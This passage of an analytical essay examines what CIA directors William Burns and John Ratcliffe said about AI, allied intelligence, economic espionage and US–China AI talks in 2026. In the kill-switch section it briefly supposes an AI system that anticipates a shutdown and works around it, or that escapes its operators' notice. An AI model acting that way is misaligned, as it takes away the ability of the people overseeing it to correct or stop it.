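The two directors have similar aims. Ratcliffe put emerging technology "right up there with China" as his top priority, and he too said that good intelligence would always need human judgement. They differ more in their attitude to risk. Burns had said that AI would help "when harnessed properly", while Ratcliffe said that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" and that the CIA would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". That is sensible for a tool that summarises newspapers, but if a tool handles the identities of sources, a mistake may be impossible to correct. In the same speech Ratcliffe said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital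 nuclear weapons", which seems at odds with his plan to experiment.

### Allies as an advantage

Burns called the work of the CIA and its partner services across the Indo-Pacific "a huge asset" in dealing with China, and one he thought China could not easily acquire. Moore said the British and American services follow a "best athlete model", giving each opportunity to whichever service is better placed. They also develop operational technology together, so each gets tools it didn't have to pay for alone.

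Moore accepted that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cooperate too, but said they do so for pragmatic reasons, without shared values. Burns agreed that their cooperation was troubling and added that Russia and China have a history of mistrust. He predicted that Russians would eventually "chafe at being the junior partner of China".

Burns may be right in the long run, but partners don't need to like each other to be useful. By his own account, Chinese supplies had already helped Putin to "significantly rebuild his defense industrial base" within about 18 months. His favourite example of partnership, the warning before the invasion of Ukraine, only partly supports his case. Burns said that almost every intelligence service except the American and British ones thought Putin was bluffing. The United States benefited from Britain, a very close ally that could confirm its judgement, and from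 many other allies that were willing to act once Russia invaded.

American export controls would be much less effective without the cooperation of allied governments, because a Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-making machines and a Taiwanese one makes most of the best chips. Burns also noticed that many countries don't want to choose between the United States and China. He called them the "hedging middle" and expected them to keep relationships with both sides, and an American government can lose their support to China.

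After he left office, Burns worried more about the harm the United States was doing to itself. In August 2025 he published an open letter in *The Atlantic*, "A Letter to America's Discarded Public Servants", to officials whom the Trump administration had dismissed. Burns, who had spent his career among such officials, accepted that the bureaucracy needed reform but argued that the dismissals were really about retribution. He called the result "great-power suicide" and imagined the leaders in Moscow and Beijing celebrating. The letter extends his argument about allies, because experienced officials, like alliances, take decades to build up and can be lost quickly.

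### Should the CIA steal secrets for American companies?

Burns spoke of protecting American technology, but since he left, others have talked about taking China's. In September 2026 the Trump administration disclosed that the CIA and other agencies had begun to broaden their spying on China, including on Chinese industry. Guancha reported that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced the expansion and that its main targets were AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of openly declaring Chinese companies to be legitimate targets, and said it firmly opposed this.

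Spying on foreign companies is not new, and American rules allow it for some purposes. If a source inside a Chinese chip factory reports that a new manufacturing process works, the CIA may tell the president or the officials who decide on export controls. But under a directive that President Obama issued in 2014, it may not collect the details of the process to give an American chipmaker a commercial advantage. The expansion that Ellis announced can comply with that rule.

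David Cohen wants to lift the ban on economic espionage. Cohen was Burns's deputy at the CIA and oversaw the 2021 reorganisation, but the proposal is his own, and Burns did not make it at Ditchley or in London. In *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), published in *Foreign Affairs* that October, Cohen argued that the ban had once made sense because the American government tried not to favour particular companies, most technology that mattered for security came from government programmes, and the United States was so far ahead that it had more to lose than to gain if everybody stole. He wrote that the crucial breakthroughs now come from private companies and that China is catching up or has caught up in many fields. He also cited a CSIS count of 224 incidents of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology.

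He would let the agencies pass stolen secrets to American companies working on the most important technologies. He would limit the targets to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the government would name the fields in advance. He also wants strict oversight to preserve competition and keep politicians from using the secrets for partisan or personal ends.

CIA officers have resisted the idea for half a century. When Stansfield Turner raised it as director in the 1970s, they did not think helping business was part of their job. In the early 1990s a case officer told another director, Robert Gates, that he was prepared to die for his country "but not for a company". The resistance also has a practical basis, because the agency relies on officers and sources taking serious risks, and some may refuse to take them for the benefit of a company's shareholders.

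Peter Chase, a former American diplomat at the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, made two other objections in the report that Guancha relayed. He argued that a government with valuable secrets to give away invites corruption, and that choosing who gets them would be a mess. He also argued that companies disclose secrets to governments because they trust governments to protect them, and asked who would want to apply for a patent in a country known for stealing technology. Patents are not his best example, because patent offices publish what they receive. His point is stronger for confidential filings, such as the data a drug company gives a regulator. A foreign company might well hesitate to submit those if it thought the CIA could pass them to a competitor, although Cohen's limits on targets would reassure companies from friendly countries.

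In AI, it would be very hard to choose which companies should receive the intelligence. If the CIA obtained a training method from a Chinese lab and gave it to one American company, it would be favouring that company over its competitors in a very valuable market. If it gave the method to all of them, hundreds of engineers would soon know, and the Chinese lab might recognise its own work and start looking for the person who had leaked it, which would endanger the source. The companies might also gain little, because the strongest public AI models are still American, and the country that is ahead usually has less to learn from stealing. Cohen's case is stronger in fields where China leads.

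## What did Burns say about the dangers of AI and how to govern it?

Burns said much less about the dangers of AI than about its uses. At Ditchley he warned that technology was advancing faster than governments could control it, and he called for a partnership on rules but didn't say who the partners should be. In London he gave an unclear answer when Roula Khalaf asked him about a kill switch. His most developed argument about avoiding disaster was that intelligence channels to China should stay open, but he didn't apply it to AI himself.

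### Technology and the "capacity to govern"

At Ditchley, Burns described how fast language models were improving, then said that trends like this kept outstripping people's expectations, their imaginations and their "capacity to govern" such powerful technologies. This is his broadest warning that covers AI. He didn't say whether governments lacked expertise, legal powers, time or something else, and he proposed no remedy such as compulsory testing or licences.

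Burns said biotechnology could unlock extraordinary solutions for health and the climate, but that its abuse and misuse "could lead to catastrophe". He did not connect this danger to AI in the lecture, though many people who worry about AI would, because a capable model might help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. He reserved the word "existential" for problems like climate change and pandemics, and said only that technology brought "possibilities and risks we can't yet fully grasp". His successor gave a much starker warning by comparing the most advanced models to digital nuclear weapons.

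Burns also discussed AI in an April 2024 interview with David Kramer at the George W. Bush Presidential Center, transcribed in Russia Matters' *CIA Director Burns on Ukraine* (2024). Kramer asked how much of a challenge technology was for the CIA, and how much of a threat authoritarian regimes posed with it. Burns replied that the CIA had to master new technology better than its rivals did. The dangers he mentioned were that hostile governments could track his officers and their sources, and that the United States could fail to compete with China. When Kramer asked what kept him up at night, Burns named terrorism, the Middle East and Ukraine, and above all the safety of his officers and their families. He did not mention AI, but this was a friendly closing question and he was hardly ranking every threat to the country.

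### The kill-switch question

Losing control of AI came up near the end of the conversation with Moore, only because Khalaf raised it. She began to ask whether there should be a kill switch if researchers reached AGI. Burns had not caught the term and asked, "If we get to where, I'm sorry?" She explained the term, said a lot of people were working on AGI, and asked again whether there should be a kill switch "in case it goes rogue".

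According to the CIA transcript, Burns replied, "Yeah. I mean I think there are huge challenges." He mentioned the exponential pace of AI development, then immediately turned to In-Q-Tel, partnerships with private companies and the need to get ahead of China. The rest of his answer was about officers working in smart cities and analysts with too much to read. Khalaf then said they had run out of time and asked both men about their favourite spy gadgets.

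Burns's "Yeah" may not have meant that he wanted a kill switch, because he often begins answers that way, whatever the question. At the Bush Center he said "Yeah" to two questions from Kramer that can't be answered with yes or no: how the state of the world compared with his decades as a diplomat, and what had surprised him most about the CIA. Nothing else in his reply to Khalaf was about shutting down an AI system. He didn't say which systems should have a kill switch, who should control it or when they should use it.

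Burns did not reject the idea of a kill switch either. He never called one unnecessary or unworkable, and because he said "huge challenges" directly after a question about AI going rogue, he may well have meant that the danger was real. He sounded sympathetic but then changed the subject.

A proper answer would have been hard to give in the last minutes of a public event. A kill switch is any means by which people can reliably shut an AI system down. This is fairly simple if the system runs in one data centre and the owner can cut the power, but much harder if copies are running in several countries or the system can anticipate a shutdown and work around it. A government that switches off its best system in a crisis also can't be sure that its rival will do the same. Burns went from the kill switch to competition with China in a single answer, but he didn't say how one might affect the other.

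### Competing with China while agreeing rules

He had been more explicit about this conflict at Ditchley, where he called technology both a main arena of competition and an area where "some basic partnership is crucial to set rules of the road". Speaking about rivalry between states and shared threats such as climate change, he admitted that competition makes cooperation harder but said "we're going to have to do both".

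This would be hard with AI. Suppose the United States and China agree that every new model must go through three months of safety tests before release. If one side keeps to the agreement and the other cheats, the honest side loses three months, so each would want to check on the other. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they can't show whether a laboratory has tested its software properly. Inspectors would need access to the laboratories and perhaps to the models, the same access each country's spies want. Intelligence services might end up doing much of the checking. Burns ran one of those services, but he didn't discuss in the lecture how to enforce the rules he wanted.

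He also gave two accounts of where rules come from. One was partnership, which requires the United States to agree on rules with somebody while the race is still going on. The other was the lead in technology that, in his view, had let the United States shape "rules, norms and standards" to suit its own interests and values. On this account, the United States should win the race and then write the rules, so competing and governing are much the same thing.

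How serious the conflict is depends on whom Burns meant. If he meant allies, as his hosts assumed, there is little conflict, since allies can develop AI together and agree on standards. But those standards wouldn't bind China, the country he was most worried about. If he meant to include China, he was asking for something much more useful but much harder to get.

The Chinese reaction to the lecture suggests how hard it would be to agree on common rules. The Ditchley Foundation (2023) reported that commentary linked to China welcomed the positive signal in Burns's remarks but questioned whether it was sincere. China wanted the United States to stop "blockading" basic technologies, which the foundation said was not going to happen. Burns wanted both to protect America's technological edge and to find some common rules, but the first aim made the second hard for Beijing to believe.

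### Would a channel to Beijing help with AI?

Burns argued more fully for talking to rivals when he discussed intelligence channels. At Ditchley he said he had quietly strengthened the CIA's channels with China, partly through his own travels, as a way of "ensuring against unnecessary misunderstandings and inadvertent collisions". These were meant to support ordinary diplomacy, such as Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing the month before. In September 2024 he told Khalaf that he had been to China twice in the past year for the same reason. Moore said he also talked to his Chinese counterparts, and that he and Burns had both used such meetings to press China about goods that were helping the Russian army.

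The argument applies even to hostile governments that don't trust each other. Both can want to avoid a war that neither intended, and each is safer if it can find out quickly what the other is doing. Burns's best example is a warning he delivered to Russia. He believed there was a real risk in the autumn of 2022 that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and Biden sent him to tell Sergey Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, what the consequences would be. Russia did not use them, though nobody outside the Kremlin can say how much the warning mattered.

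Burns did not extend this reasoning to AI at Ditchley, at the Bush Center or in London. Extending it is an inference, but the case for it is fairly strong. If an AI agent run by a criminal group in China broke into the control system of an American power grid, officials in Washington might take it for the start of a military attack. If they could reach someone in Beijing who said that the government wasn't responsible and would help to stop it, they would have a reason to wait.

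But the official in Beijing may not know what happened. When two warships collide, both navies can soon work out whose ships they were and who gave the orders. The people running an AI system may not understand why it did something, or may not have noticed that it did. They would also be reluctant to admit losing control of an advanced system, since this would reveal both a weakness and a capability.

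The other side also has to believe a warning. At the Bush Center, Burns explained the "duty to warn", which since the 1970s has required American intelligence services to tell others about terrorist attacks that could kill civilians, unless doing so would endanger officers or particularly sensitive intelligence. The United States warned Iran about a planned attack there, and it gave Russia what Burns called quite precise information before an Islamic State attack on a large entertainment venue in Moscow. The Russian services did not act on the warning, and Russian officials later blamed Ukraine and even the United States. A warning about AI could fail in the same way if Beijing received accurate information about a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model but concluded that Washington wanted to slow its developer down.

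The reasoning therefore applies to accidents and false alarms, provided the two sides have talked enough beforehand to take each other seriously. *Before the first AI crisis*, an article by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, likewise calls for a "habit of talking" before anything goes wrong. A channel would help much less with deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using biotechnology, or with a system that neither government could stop.

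### The talks of November 2026

The two governments have since begun to build something like this, though publicly rather than through their spies. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name.

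Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to Shi and Liu (2026) in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. This is very close to Burns's case for intelligence channels. Bessent also said that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", as Newsroom America reported in *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Burns had used both terms at Ditchley, but they were already common among Western officials, so Bessent's use of them is not evidence that Burns influenced the policy.

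The dialogue lets the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It does not commit either side to slow down, according to another ChinaTechNews article, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump and Xi still disagreed about regulation when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

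The closest thing to a rule came out the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing the agreement, first as meaning that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later as meaning that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would satisfy the second version but probably violate the first. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

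Bessent insisted that competition would not affect it. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Burns had said that the two countries would have to both compete and cooperate, and by November 2026 they were trying to. Licences and export rules backed the competition, but the cooperation consisted mainly of a promise to talk and a principle that each side could interpret for itself.

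### What he left unanswered

Burns left three large questions open in the Ditchley lecture, the Bush Center interview and the conversation with Moore. He may have said more about them to Congress, or in interviews since he left office.

Burns did not say how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI or what governments should do about it beforehand, though Khalaf's question gave him his best opportunity to do so.

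Burns also didn't discuss mistakes in intelligence that AI helps to produce. Suppose a model summarizes 500 intercepted messages and writes that a general's troops will move, when the general said they would move if a bridge was repaired. The president could then receive a false warning of war. Burns didn't say how analysts check for such mistakes or whether the president learns that AI contributed to a report. The red teaming he and Moore described tested secrecy, so it wouldn't catch this kind of mistake.

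The third question is privacy. Burns wanted AI to search vast amounts of open-source and secretly acquired data, much of which is bound to concern people of no interest to the CIA. The volume of data once protected them, as it protected spies, and AI removes that protection. At the Bush Center, Burns criticised China for monitoring and intimidating its citizens abroad. A few minutes later he talked about the danger that data mining poses to American officers and their sources, and about the CIA's need to get better at it, but he didn't say what limits the agency should observe.

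His job explains part of this. A CIA director informs policy but does not make it, and Burns told the Ditchley audience that his role was to help the president and senior policymakers understand the world and shape it. If he had called for a law on kill switches or proposed terms for a treaty with China, he would have been doing policymakers' work and perhaps undercutting them. He did sometimes take public positions on policy, as when he called decoupling foolish and argued for aid to Ukraine days before Congress voted on it. But he knew those subjects well, and AI regulation was outside his experience. His job explains less about errors and privacy, because he was responsible for how the CIA itself used AI and could have described its safeguards in general terms without naming a system or a source.
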